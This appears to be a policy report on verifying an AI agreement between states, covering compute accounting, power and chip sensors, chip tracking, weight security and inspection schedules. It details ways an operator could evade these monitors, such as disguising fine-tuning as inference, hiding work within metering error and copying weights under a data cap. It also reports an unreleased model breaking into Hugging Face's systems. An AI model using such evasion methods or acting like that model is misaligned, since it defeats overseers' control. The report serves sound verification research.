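One way to protect users' privacy is to let inspectors see only totals. Anthropic introduced a system called Clio for this purpose in 2024. A model summarises each conversation without personal details, software groups similar summaries, and staff see descriptions only of groups large enough to hide the individuals in them. In November 2025, Anthropic used the method to estimate that 36 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai concerned computing and mathematics, a figure Stein reproduces. Totals like these could reveal a large change in how people use a model, but they would probably hide 100 violations among 100 million conversations, because a group that small might fall below the minimum size. They also wouldn't identify the accounts responsible for the violations.

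Another reply is to analyze the logs where customers store them. With its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced in 2026, Anthropic plans to let business customers keep their logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems look for signs of serious misuse over time and send alerts to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of each alert, and customers can share more if they want to appeal. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, customers investigate the alerts through their own systems.

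Both systems assume that the customer is honest and wants to find intruders or misbehaving staff. A customer that is itself breaking the rules would hold the evidence and could learn of the alert before anyone else. A version for inspectors, which is still only a proposal, would have to run on the provider's premises with data the customer couldn't delete. The inspector still couldn't browse the logs for kinds of violation that nobody had thought to program the system to detect.

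Inspectors would learn least from yes-or-no answers. They might ask whether any account without a vetting file had received a response from the model in March, and approved software would search the log and return "yes" or "no". Attestation could show which software had produced that answer. The inspectors would still have to limit the number of questions, because 20 well-chosen ones can single out one account among a million. The answers would also come without explanation, so a "yes" might mean that the provider had served a hostile state or that a clerk had misspelled a customer's name in the vetting file.

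Someone would then have to look at the entry itself, and the agreement would have to specify who. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk about OpenAI's work on such systems, Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are awkward for an agreement between states because both sides would have to approve the search software again after every change.

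## What can cloud and data-centre records show?

A provider can leave a request out of its usage log, but it still has to process the request on a chip. The company that runs the data centre normally knows which chips were busy, because it bills customers for chip time or divides that time among its own teams. Its records list which customer used which chips, when, and for what declared purpose. In compute accounting, inspectors would compare these records with the work the chips could have done and look for a gap. Compute accounting between states is still only a proposal.

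### Adding up chip time

Baker and colleagues would count chips rather than electricity or data because they think this is less intrusive. Electricity has many other uses, and stored data is hard to find because it takes up so little space.

The inspectors start by counting the chips of each type. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if states let inspectors into their data centres to count chips and install cameras that show whether any leave. The inspectors then multiply the number of chips by the length of the period. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. The operator declares every job it ran, and the inspectors subtract these from the total, as in this invented month:

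| Entry | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (10,000 chips for 720 hours) | 7,200,000 |
| Answering users' requests | 4,900,000 |
| Approved fine-tuning | 100,000 |
| Other customers' jobs | 1,300,000 |
| Idle or under repair | 800,000 |
| Unexplained | 100,000 |

The unexplained time is 1.4 per cent of the total. Someone may have forgotten to record a job, or the operator may be hiding one. The two states would have to agree how large a gap the inspectors may ignore. If the limit were 1 per cent, or 72,000 chip-hours, this operator would have to explain the gap.

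An account can also be false even if it balances. The operator might list busy chips as idle, describe a forbidden job as a permitted one, or claim that a job needed more time than it did. Overstated job times are particularly hard to detect because no operator uses its chips at their full theoretical speed. Baker and colleagues write that training commonly reaches about half of that speed. Suppose the operator claims to reach 35 per cent of it on all its jobs but reaches 40. The jobs then need only seven-eighths of the declared time, which leaves almost 800,000 chip-hours in the example for other work.

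If the inspectors assumed that every operator is highly efficient, an honest operator with slower software would have a gap it couldn't explain. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best efficiency that operators can reach in practice and helping them reach it. Between rivals, this help would transfer technology, though the researchers expect the gains to be limited.

The inspectors check a sample of the jobs to find false entries. They can re-run parts of a job on a trusted cluster, much as they would with logged requests. They can also install network taps, devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and compare this traffic with what the declared job should produce. Taps between chips would reveal the most, but manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware that connects them. Taps between servers miss more of the traffic. Taps of either kind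 are of little use if the operator encrypts the data and keeps the key. Power meters are easier to add to an existing data centre, and several studies in 2026 examined what they can reveal.

### What fits inside the gap

Training takes about 6 operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each weight that the model uses to process a token. (Some models use only part of their weights at a time.) Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model with 100 billion active parameters on 1 billion tokens:

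6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations.

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of the theoretical maximum for an Nvidia H100, the job takes

6 × 10²⁰ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.5 million chip-seconds, or 417 chip-hours.

The 10,000 chips could finish the job in two and a half minutes. A metering error of 1 per cent over 30 days is 72,000 chip-hours, enough for about 170 such jobs. Harmful fine-tuning can take much less computing, since as few as 100 examples can weaken a model's refusals. If each example had 1,000 tokens, training on all of them once would take 150 chip-seconds.

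A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations is about 830,000 times larger than the fine-tuning job. It would take 347 million chip-hours, or about 145 days on 100,000 chips. The cluster in the example would need almost four years, even if it did no other work. If the cluster's monthly account had a 1 per cent error, it would still reveal any hidden job larger than about 10²³ operations. Capacity totals can therefore expose the large retraining that clause 5 forbids without a new test, but not the fine-tuning that clause 4 restricts.

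Inspectors would need to account for chip-hours separately at each site. In a national total of 4 million chips, one per cent of a year's chip-hours is 350 million, enough to hide the whole training run. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. Chips at many sites would have to exchange large amounts of data to train one model together, and inspectors could look for that traffic. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to make training across sites easier.

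### How much a power meter can rule out

An error of 1 per cent is optimistic if the inspectors have only a power meter. Even if the meter is very accurate, they still have to estimate the number of operations from the electricity used. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured how uncertain this estimate is on Nvidia A100 chips, an older model, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026).

In one common number format, an operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly depending on which numbers the chip multiplied. Inspectors who know only the total must allow for the most expensive honest work. An operator whose declared work is cheap can spend the difference on hidden work:

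hidden operations = ((*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ) × *C* + *E*) / *q*.

Here *r*ₘₐₓ and *r*ₘᵢₙ are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, *C* is the number of declared operations, *E* is the uncertainty about the chip's other energy use, and *q* is the energy per hidden operation. The least energy-intensive hidden operations use about 0.51 picojoules each, so each declared operation could mask the energy use of roughly two hidden ones.

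The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. A fully occupied chip has no spare time, while a chip with little declared work has little to disguise the hidden work. The worst case for the inspectors is in between, when declared work takes up 42 per cent of the chip's capacity. The meter then can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster number format. The figure assumes that every condition favours the cheat at once. In an actual trial, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 times capacity.

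The bound falls to 0.059 if the inspectors re-run the declared work, know the chip's clock speed and can make further assumptions about its state and the kind of hidden work it might be running. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of confirming clock speed is ready for use. They measured single chips and don't extend the result to whole data centres. If the same share applied to the 10,000-chip cluster, it would amount to about 425,000 chip-hours a month, enough for more than 1,000 of the fine-tuning jobs.

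### How training differs from inference

Inspectors can learn more from how power use changes over time. When thousands of chips train a model together, they calculate at the same moment, then use less power while they exchange results. The cycle repeats about once a second. Users' requests arrive irregularly, so power use in a cluster that answers them usually doesn't follow a regular cycle.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. The most effective disguise tested hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods, but the method still identified 87 per cent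 of those runs within a day. In a small experiment, training with this disguise needed 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result, which a determined state might accept.

The researchers had no measurements from a real data centre and largely devised their own model of inference. Other work with a regular cycle, including some kinds of inference, can cause a false alarm. The method is designed to detect one job that dominates a site. It had to ignore the four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs that always ran in the background of the simulated data centre, which together accounted for a tenth of its peak power. A facility meter of this kind could therefore help with clause 5 but not with clause 4.

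A sensor on each chip could reveal smaller jobs. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 other activities. A classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the updating of the model's weights, which does not happen during inference.

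Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. When trained on the other disguises, the classifier detected three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. The fourth mixed inference with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of parameters. The classifier detected it 48 to 88 per cent of the time, and adding a rule for spotting the weight updates raised this to at least 98 per cent. But these results come from one chip, and the researchers don't claim to have tried every disguise.

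Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, instead used readings from the built-in sensors of nine types of chip. They too had the most trouble detecting LoRA mixed with inference, and caught only 43 per cent of it in the hardest case. The operator's software reports these readings, so a dishonest operator could also substitute old ones.

A classifier may miss a disguise that its designers didn't anticipate. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) therefore recorded only permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. On one H200 with a small model, this method detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference. The episodes lasted five seconds to four minutes, and the median delay before an alarm was three seconds. The method raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips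 would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, although a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain.

The recording has to include all permitted work and nothing else. If inspectors leave out a permitted activity, the system raises constant alarms, which reveal the mistake. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the system can miss later training without any sign of trouble.

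Clause 4 would cause the same problem even if nobody cheated. It permits approved fine-tuning, so the recording would have to include fine-tuning, and the system might then ignore all fine-tuning. A sensor could show that a chip had spent two minutes fine-tuning a model, but not which model, what data was used or whether both states had approved the job.

### Limits on connections and records of jobs

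The two states could also make large training runs impractical instead of trying to detect them. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of chips (128, for example) with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections would be enough for users' questions and the model's answers, but not for the data that chips exchange when they train a large model together. This would need only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. But a single group of 128 chips could still finish the fine-tuning job in a little over three hours.

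To enforce clause 4, inspectors need a record of each job. It would contain hashes of the model before and after fine-tuning, a hash of the training data, the approval, and which chips ran the job and when. The inspectors could then re-run part of the job to check that the record is accurate. They would still have to check that the operator hadn't left out a job that took only a few minutes.

One proposal is to put a secure processor next to each AI chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory, which inspectors would compare with the declared job. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Attestation by the AI chips themselves could serve the same purpose if their security improved. The states could also control access to the weights, since nobody can fine-tune a model without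 its weights.

If a customer breaks the rules on rented chips, inspectors also have to work out whether the cloud company was involved. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations. These companies and governments are often likely to notice a problem before foreign inspectors do, so failing to report it could be a sign of complicity.

### Data centres that nobody declared

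Records from declared sites can't reveal a copy of the model at an undeclared site. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret sites, because only a narrow supply chain can produce advanced ones. Baker and colleagues would check random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, using visits, cameras and hard-to-fake identification numbers. Chips already in use are harder to track, because inspectors would have to find out where they are and who owns them.

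Random checks work well when many chips are missing. If 1 per cent of 4 million registered chips had disappeared, 299 checks would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of choosing at least one missing chip. If only 1,000 had disappeared, inspectors would need about 12,000 checks for the same chance. A thousand chips would take almost 40 years to complete the large training run, but they could finish the fine-tuning job in 25 minutes and then serve the altered model to many users.

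Chips could also report their own location. Servers in several countries would each send a chip a signal and use the reply time to calculate the chip's maximum distance. Inspectors wouldn't need to enter the building, but an attacker who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the location.

People involved with a hidden site may also reveal it. Baker and colleagues point out that construction workers, maintenance staff and suppliers would know about an undeclared data centre, and that a state trying to hide one from satellites might need specialist contractors. Relying on such people is more promising for finding a large building than for finding one server in an ordinary office. Scher and Thiergart think states may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, because several sites with about 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run. A single server might be enough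 to run a copy of an existing model.

### Keeping the weights in place

Since a small copy is hard to find, it would be better to prevent anyone from making one. Scher and Thiergart propose using strong security to stop the weights from leaving a data centre, and then monitoring that data centre closely. This would also help with clause 4, because all fine-tuning would have to happen on machines the inspectors already watch.

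Companies normally design their security to keep outsiders from stealing the weights. Under the example agreement, though, the owner may want to remove a copy, and the owner controls access to the building. At 2 bytes per parameter, a 100-billion-parameter model takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The inspectors would have to control storage devices and outgoing data as well as the chips.

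A cap on outgoing data would slow down anyone trying to send the weights over the network and give inspectors more time to notice, but it wouldn't make copying impossible. Suppose a site sends users 1 million tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each, and inspectors cap outgoing data at that rate. Copying the weights would take about 14 hours if it used the entire connection, but users would get no answers during that time. If the operator could divert only 1 per cent of the traffic without attracting attention, copying would take 58 days.

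The approach also has to start early, because backups and copies on cloud partners' machines may exist before the agreement takes effect, and the inspectors might never find them all. The proposal comes too late for an open-weight model, whose weights are already public. A popular model needs many chips, and its provider may want to run it in several countries so that users get quick answers. The provider would have to give up some of this convenience.

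### What the records would reveal to a rival

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, sets out the main political objection in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026). He draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's work on why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal the rival's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a war. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden activities take place in the same building, as can happen with an AI cluster, which may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces.

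A rival could use cloud records to learn how quickly a country can redirect its chips in a crisis and which sites do military work. The timing of jobs might reveal when a company was preparing a new model. Totals reveal less, but a rival could combine them with satellite images and job advertisements, or keep them until better AI systems could extract more from them. Sensor readings could also help a rival. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical measurements of chips to recover models' designs and weights. The detailed readings that might expose a short fine-tuning job are therefore also more useful to a spy than a monthly electricity total.

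Daley describes how this could become a vicious circle. A state that fears espionage restricts access, which makes its rival less certain that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of espionage. Better technology might not help, because the same analysis that finds violations can also uncover secrets.

Most replies to this objection try to give inspectors an answer without showing them the data behind it. *Article VII* of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also includes a blunter option. If an international agency couldn't verify how an operator was using its chips, the operator would have to switch them off.

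| Reply | What inspectors would learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse sensor readings on site, with devices that both sides have examined | Whether the readings fit the declared work | Tests on single chips; equipment for whole sites needs development |
| Re-run jobs on a cluster that both sides guard | Whether a job matches its record | The clusters still have to be built |
| Put a secure processor beside each chip | Whether the chip did the declared job | Design stage |
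| Limit the connections between groups of chips | That the limit is in place | Probably feasible with small changes to existing technology |
| Use methods that disclose as little as possible | The answer to an agreed question | Tested on six narrow tasks, not against a state |
| Switch off chips whose use nobody can verify | That the chips are off | Possible now, but very costly for the owner |

Daley thinks an inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on their promises to ignore what they don't need. He calls this requirement "filterability". He accepts that some leakage is unavoidable, and says it is still conjecture that this would work for AI data centres against a hostile state.

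The example agreement might reduce the problem because it covers only one named model. If the weights stayed in a few commercial data centres, the inspectors would need detailed job records only from those sites. Elsewhere they could just count chips, and a military data centre could keep its work secret. But if a copy had already reached a military site, the inspectors would have no right to look for it there.

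## How often should inspectors return, and what should trigger a new test?

Records and meters can cover the weeks when no inspector is present, but inspectors still have to visit occasionally to check that the records are genuine and the meters work. A return visit may involve only reading logs and counting chips, which could take a few days. It may also include a new test of the model, which can take several weeks. The two states could fix the dates in advance, choose them at random, or wait for an event such as a new checkpoint.

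### Fixed dates

Suppose inspectors come every *T* months, and each visit has a probability *p* of detecting a violation that is under way. If the violation starts at a random time, the next visit is *T*/2 months away on average. The inspectors need 1/*p* visits on average, which adds 1/*p* − 1 further intervals. The mean delay before detection is therefore

*T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2).

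A violator who knows the inspection dates will start just after a visit, so the first chance of detection is a full interval away. The mean delay before detection is then *T*/*p*, where *T* is the interval between visits and *p* is the chance of detection at each visit. With visits every six months and a 50 per cent chance of detection at each, the mean delay is 12 months for a violator who starts just after a visit and 9 months for one who starts at a random time.

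Visiting every three months instead would halve both delays, to 4.5 and 6 months, but only if each inspection were still as good. If the same staff had to make twice as many visits and *p* fell to 25 per cent, the delay for a random start would rise to 10.5 months, and the delay for a planned start would still be 12 months.

The formula also assumes that each visit is an independent chance to catch a violation. If inspectors miss a violation because their method can't detect it, they will miss it every time they use that method. For example, a power meter for a whole building won't reveal a small fine-tuning job, however often inspectors read the meter. Inspectors would do better to change their methods between visits.

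Inspections on fixed dates are worst at catching short violations. A company could serve unvetted customers for a month between two visits and then close their accounts, and the inspectors would never find out if this left no trace.

### Random dates

Now suppose a visit is equally likely on every day, with an average of one every six months. The chance of at least one visit during a particular month is

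1 − e^(−1/6) ≈ 15 per cent.

If each visit detects only half of the violations under way, the chance of catching a one-month violation falls to about 8 per cent. That is low, but a violator can no longer reduce it to zero by timing the violation to fall between scheduled visits.

| With *p* = 50 per cent | Fixed visits every six months | Random visits, one every six months on average |
|---|---|---|
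| Mean delay, violation starts at a random time | 9 months | 12 months |
| Mean delay, violation starts just after a visit | 12 months | 12 months |
| Chance of detecting a continuing violation within a year | 75% | 63% |
| Chance of detecting a one-month violation planned to fall between fixed visits, if it leaves no trace | 0% | 8% |

Random visits are worse at catching long violations because the time between visits varies, and some gaps last more than a year. More visits would help, but catching short violations this way is expensive. Inspectors would have to make about 8 random visits a year for an even chance that one falls in a particular month, and 36 for a 95 per cent chance.

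The states could send inspectors once in each half-year, on a random day, and add a few visits at fully random times. Without the additional visits, a company inspected in January would know that it would not be inspected again until at least July.

Surprise also depends on how much notice the inspectors give. An operator can switch a filter back on or delete a fine-tuned model in minutes, so even an hour's notice could let it hide a violation that left no record.

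Good records largely solve the problem of violations that begin and end between visits. If the job records and chip accounts from February still exist in June, inspectors who visit in June can find a violation that ended in February. The chance of catching it with fixed visits then rises from zero to the chance that inspectors spot it in the records.

The operator has to keep records until the inspectors arrive. Under the usual 30-day retention period, a half-yearly visit would cover only about a sixth of the conversations. Random visits require longer retention because the next one may be many months off. For a 95 per cent chance that a record still exists at the next visit, the operator would have to keep it for about 18 months. Keeping hashes, account lists and job records that long is easy, but keeping conversations is not.

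### Visits after an event

A new checkpoint, wider access, changed safeguards, a serious incident, or an anomaly in the records could each reasonably bring inspectors back. Responding to these events lets inspectors act quickly and avoid repeating tests when nothing has changed. CAISI tested Claude Fable 5's repaired safeguards within three weeks of the release, when a half-yearly visit would still have been months away.

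The weakness of retesting only after specified events is that inspectors often learn of those events from the operator. Triggers are a good way to decide when to test declared changes, such as the open replacement of a checkpoint, but a company that secretly fine-tunes a model will not report it. To find undeclared changes, inspectors still need records and visits that don't depend on the operator's honesty.

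The states could make some retests automatic. Any new hash on the signed deployment list could trigger a short test, and a large change in the score could trigger a longer one.

Automatic triggers based on anomalies are harder to design because of false alarms. A system that checks 20 declared data centres every day and wrongly reports a problem in 1 per cent of checks would send inspectors on 73 unnecessary visits a year. An operator could also cause harmless anomalies on purpose, to exhaust the inspectors or teach them to ignore the alarms. It would be sensible to ask the operator for an explanation and the relevant records first, and to visit if these were unconvincing. The agreement would have to require a reply within a day or two, so that the operator couldn't stall.

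Each clause of the example agreement needs a different mixture:

| Clause | Main rule for returning | Event that should bring inspectors back sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 1, declared data centres only | Fixed dates for counting chips, because a large site takes months to build | Missing chips, or signs of an undeclared site |
| 2, vetted users only | Random dates, because a provider can open and close an account within an hour | A large increase in the number of users |
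| 3, tested safeguards | Random dates, because an operator can switch filters off and on | A new filter, or a newly discovered way past the old ones |
| 4, approved fine-tuning | Random dates, with a sample of job records each time | A job without an approval, or unexplained chip time |
| 5, new test for a retrained version | A trigger, with a new test before each new version enters service | Signs of a large undeclared training run |

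### How arms-control bodies decided

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases its inspection intervals on conversion time, its estimate of how long a state would need to turn a given nuclear material into the metal parts of a weapon. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal takes about 7 to 10 days. Spent reactor fuel takes 1 to 3 months, and low-enriched uranium takes 3 to 12 months.

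The IAEA uses these estimates to set timeliness goals, the periods within which it aims to detect missing material. The goal is one month for separated plutonium and unused highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched and natural uranium. The agency can allow longer periods in a country where it has concluded there is no undeclared nuclear material. Even the strictest goal is a compromise, since a month is longer than the estimated 7 to 10 days needed for metal.

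The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an analysis from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. That averages about one every five months per facility, though the agency gives more attention to places with more dangerous material.

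Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors permanently at one of the other's missile factories. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. This left no gap between visits, and it worked because missiles are large and had to leave through a gate. Watching the exits would be less effective for AI, because a model's weights fit on a portable drive. Resident inspectors at a data centre might still be useful, since they could check its equipment at random times without alerting the operator by travelling there.

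Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member that suspects a violation can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory at short notice, but no member has ever done so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states don't use this kind of right against a violator that has a powerful ally. A government may also fear looking foolish if the inspectors find nothing, or expect a challenge in return. The right may deter some violations even if nobody uses it, but the two states in the example agreement shouldn't rely on such a right as their main check.

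A nuclear test is over in an instant, so no schedule of visits could catch one. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty therefore relies on a network of 337 facilities to monitor for shock waves, sound and radioactive traces. The treaty has never entered into force, so its on-site inspections are not yet available, but the network already operates and has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Secret fine-tuning is also quick, but it produces no signal that a distant station could detect, so sensors for it would have to be inside the data centre.

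Andersson Sundén and colleagues also looked for patterns in a database of 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, 95 per cent of the mechanisms used the states' own inspectors and 4.9 per cent used inspectors from an international organisation. In treaties with more members, 47.4 per cent used inspectors from an international organisation. These organisations used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

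The database also contains ten clauses that forbid interfering with a state's own surveillance systems, such as satellites, and seven that forbid concealment from them. All 17 are in two-state treaties. The analysis suggests that similar clauses could protect a state's own monitoring of power use and chip movements under an AI treaty. The example agreement also has only two parties, so these clauses would suit it.

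The figures come from a two-day research workshop in April 2026 and count what treaties provided for. They don't show which arrangements caught the most violations or how often inspectors should visit. Two-state treaties may also have used less remote monitoring because many date from the Cold War, when the equipment was worse.

The comparison with AI is imperfect for three reasons, according to the analysis:

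- The same chips can train a medical model or one designed for cyberattacks. An inspector who finds sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, has found a violation, but an inspector who finds a chip has to judge what it is for.
- International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who work on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI inspectorate would train people whom the companies it inspected wanted to hire.
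- The chemical weapons rules of 1997 still largely work because the weapons have changed little. AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their methods.

The first difference is smaller for nuclear inspectors, because they also deal with material that can fuel a power station or a bomb. The third difference matters most for the schedule, because the IAEA can use the same conversion times for decades.

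For a treaty with many members, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend relying mainly on continuous monitoring, with on-site inspections after an anomaly, at a member's request, or routinely at the most important sites. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. This addresses the main weakness of the chemical weapons rule, but only if the states can keep false alarms rare enough for the system to stay credible.

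### When AI companies test again

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies and found that 9 include rules on when the company tests its own models. Some set a maximum time between tests, some specify events that trigger a new test, and some do both.

| Framework | Time limit | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements | Fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training that also counts gains in efficiency |
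| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | A report on all its public models every three to six months | Public release of a significantly more capable model |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | No fixed interval in its process for assessing risk | A gain in capability that could undermine the earlier judgement |
| Microsoft, as METR described it in December 2025 | A first check at least every six months | A full assessment if the first check shows leading capabilities |
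| Naver, a South Korean company, as METR described it in December 2025 | Every three months, as a goal | Sixfold increase in performance |

Anthropic's experience shows that a short interval can make tests worse. Its first policy required tests every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one round three days late. Anthropic (2026), in its history of the policy, says that the delay led to better tests and that the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing them. The same trade-off appears in the formula, where more frequent visits don't help if each one becomes less likely to find anything.

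Anthropic's later six-month rule covered existing models as well as new ones. METR quotes Anthropic as saying it used calendar time because it could not measure how much fine-tuning and similar methods had improved a model. An institute would face the same problem if a checkpoint stayed the same but the tools around it changed.

Anthropic replaced this rule in February 2026. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report on all public models every three to six months, but not with each release. If the company publicly releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis. For an internal model, it must do so within 30 days of finding that the model could pose much greater risks of certain kinds, such as sabotage by the AI. The reports must include evaluation results for each model they cover, but the policy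 sets no maximum age for these results, so Anthropic may or may not retest an older model for a new report.

Google DeepMind has also narrowed its trigger for a new assessment. Its 2025 framework called for one if a later version of a model had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also requires the company to believe that the change could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The company runs quicker checks, including automated benchmarks, to decide this.

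In the same framework, Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below the capability levels it considers dangerous, so that a model should set off an alert at one assessment before it could reach a dangerous level by the next. If AI progress makes this safety margin too small, the company may test more often or adjust the threshold.

OpenAI relies more on events. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework, as METR quotes it, covered significant changes in how a model was deployed, such as allowing fine-tuning, publishing the weights or adding major features. It also covered small updates that unexpectedly made a model much more capable. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another might have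 reached the framework's critical level for cyber capabilities.

An institute could attach to each test report a list of conditions that would make the result unreliable, such as attackers being able to afford ten times as many tokens or someone publishing a universal jailbreak. The states would then have agreed on the triggers for a new test before either had an interest in disputing them. OpenAI follows a similar practice under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. When it decides that a risk is acceptable, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold.

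None of these company rules would be enough for an agreement between states. They cover tests that the company arranges for itself, and the company usually judges whether a change is large enough to require a new test. The rules also change often. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026. Frequent revision makes sense in a new field, but the two states would have to write the triggers into their own agreement. Otherwise, a company could change them without asking either government.

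### How quickly would inspectors have to act?

The nearest AI equivalent of the IAEA's conversion time is the time from a breach until the violator has something dangerous. It varies greatly by clause. An operator can switch off a filter in seconds. The fine-tuning job in the earlier example would take about six and a half hours on 64 chips. In the example with a cap on outgoing data, copying the weights over the network took between 14 hours and 58 days. The large training run took 145 days on 100,000 chips.

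Periodic visits could interrupt only the slowest of these runs. Suppose the violator starts the 145-day run just after an inspection, and each later visit has a 50 per cent chance of detecting it. Monthly visits would give the inspectors four chances before the run ended, and a 94 per cent chance of detecting it at least once. Visits every three months would give them one chance, and half-yearly visits would give them none. Half-yearly visits could still reveal the run afterwards if the operator's records were complete, but the new model would already exist.

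If a company changed a model's filters or fine-tuned it without approval, even weekly inspections would usually come too late to prevent the harm. The states could penalize violations that inspectors discovered later, which might deter a company that expected to be caught. To prevent the harm, the states would need automatic controls, such as servers that run only approved weights.

The speed of AI progress affects how soon another model will be able to do what the tested one can't. Recent estimates, including one AISI published in May 2026, suggest that the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take humans, doubles about every four months. At that rate, the best models would handle tasks 2.8 times as long after six months and 8 times as long after a year.

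Suppose the states considered a model dangerous if it could complete tasks *k* times as long as today's best model can. If the trend continued, a model would reach that level after

4 × log₂ *k* months.

For *k* = 4, this is eight months. If an institute needed two months to test a new model and agree on a response, it would have to review the newest models at least every six months. For *k* = 2, it would have to review them at least every two months. The calculation is rough because the trend may speed up or slow down, and because a model that can work on longer tasks is not necessarily more dangerous by the same factor.

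This trend is measured across successive models, each with new weights, so it doesn't mean that one unchanged model improves every four months. The four-month figure is therefore a guide to how often the states should review which models their agreement covers, not a reason to retest the same checkpoint three times a year.

An unchanged model can still gain from better tools or more computing. AISI got a sevenfold increase in task length from a larger token budget. That equals about eleven months of progress if task length doubles every four months, but it came from one change in the test, and nobody has established how quickly such gains accumulate for a single model. Until someone does, the institute could retest the checkpoint whenever computing prices fall sharply or much better tools are released. It could also retest about every six months, because many small improvements may add up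 without any one of them triggering a retest.

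## What checks after release do laws and company pledges already require?

Under the European Union's code of practice on AI, some developers already have to send a regulator a new report on their best models every six months. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most advanced models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. An agreement between rival countries could build on some of these rules and pledges, though none were designed to let one country check on another.

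### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes special duties on providers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that this group includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a fiftieth of the large training run in the earlier example. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce serious risks. It must also protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

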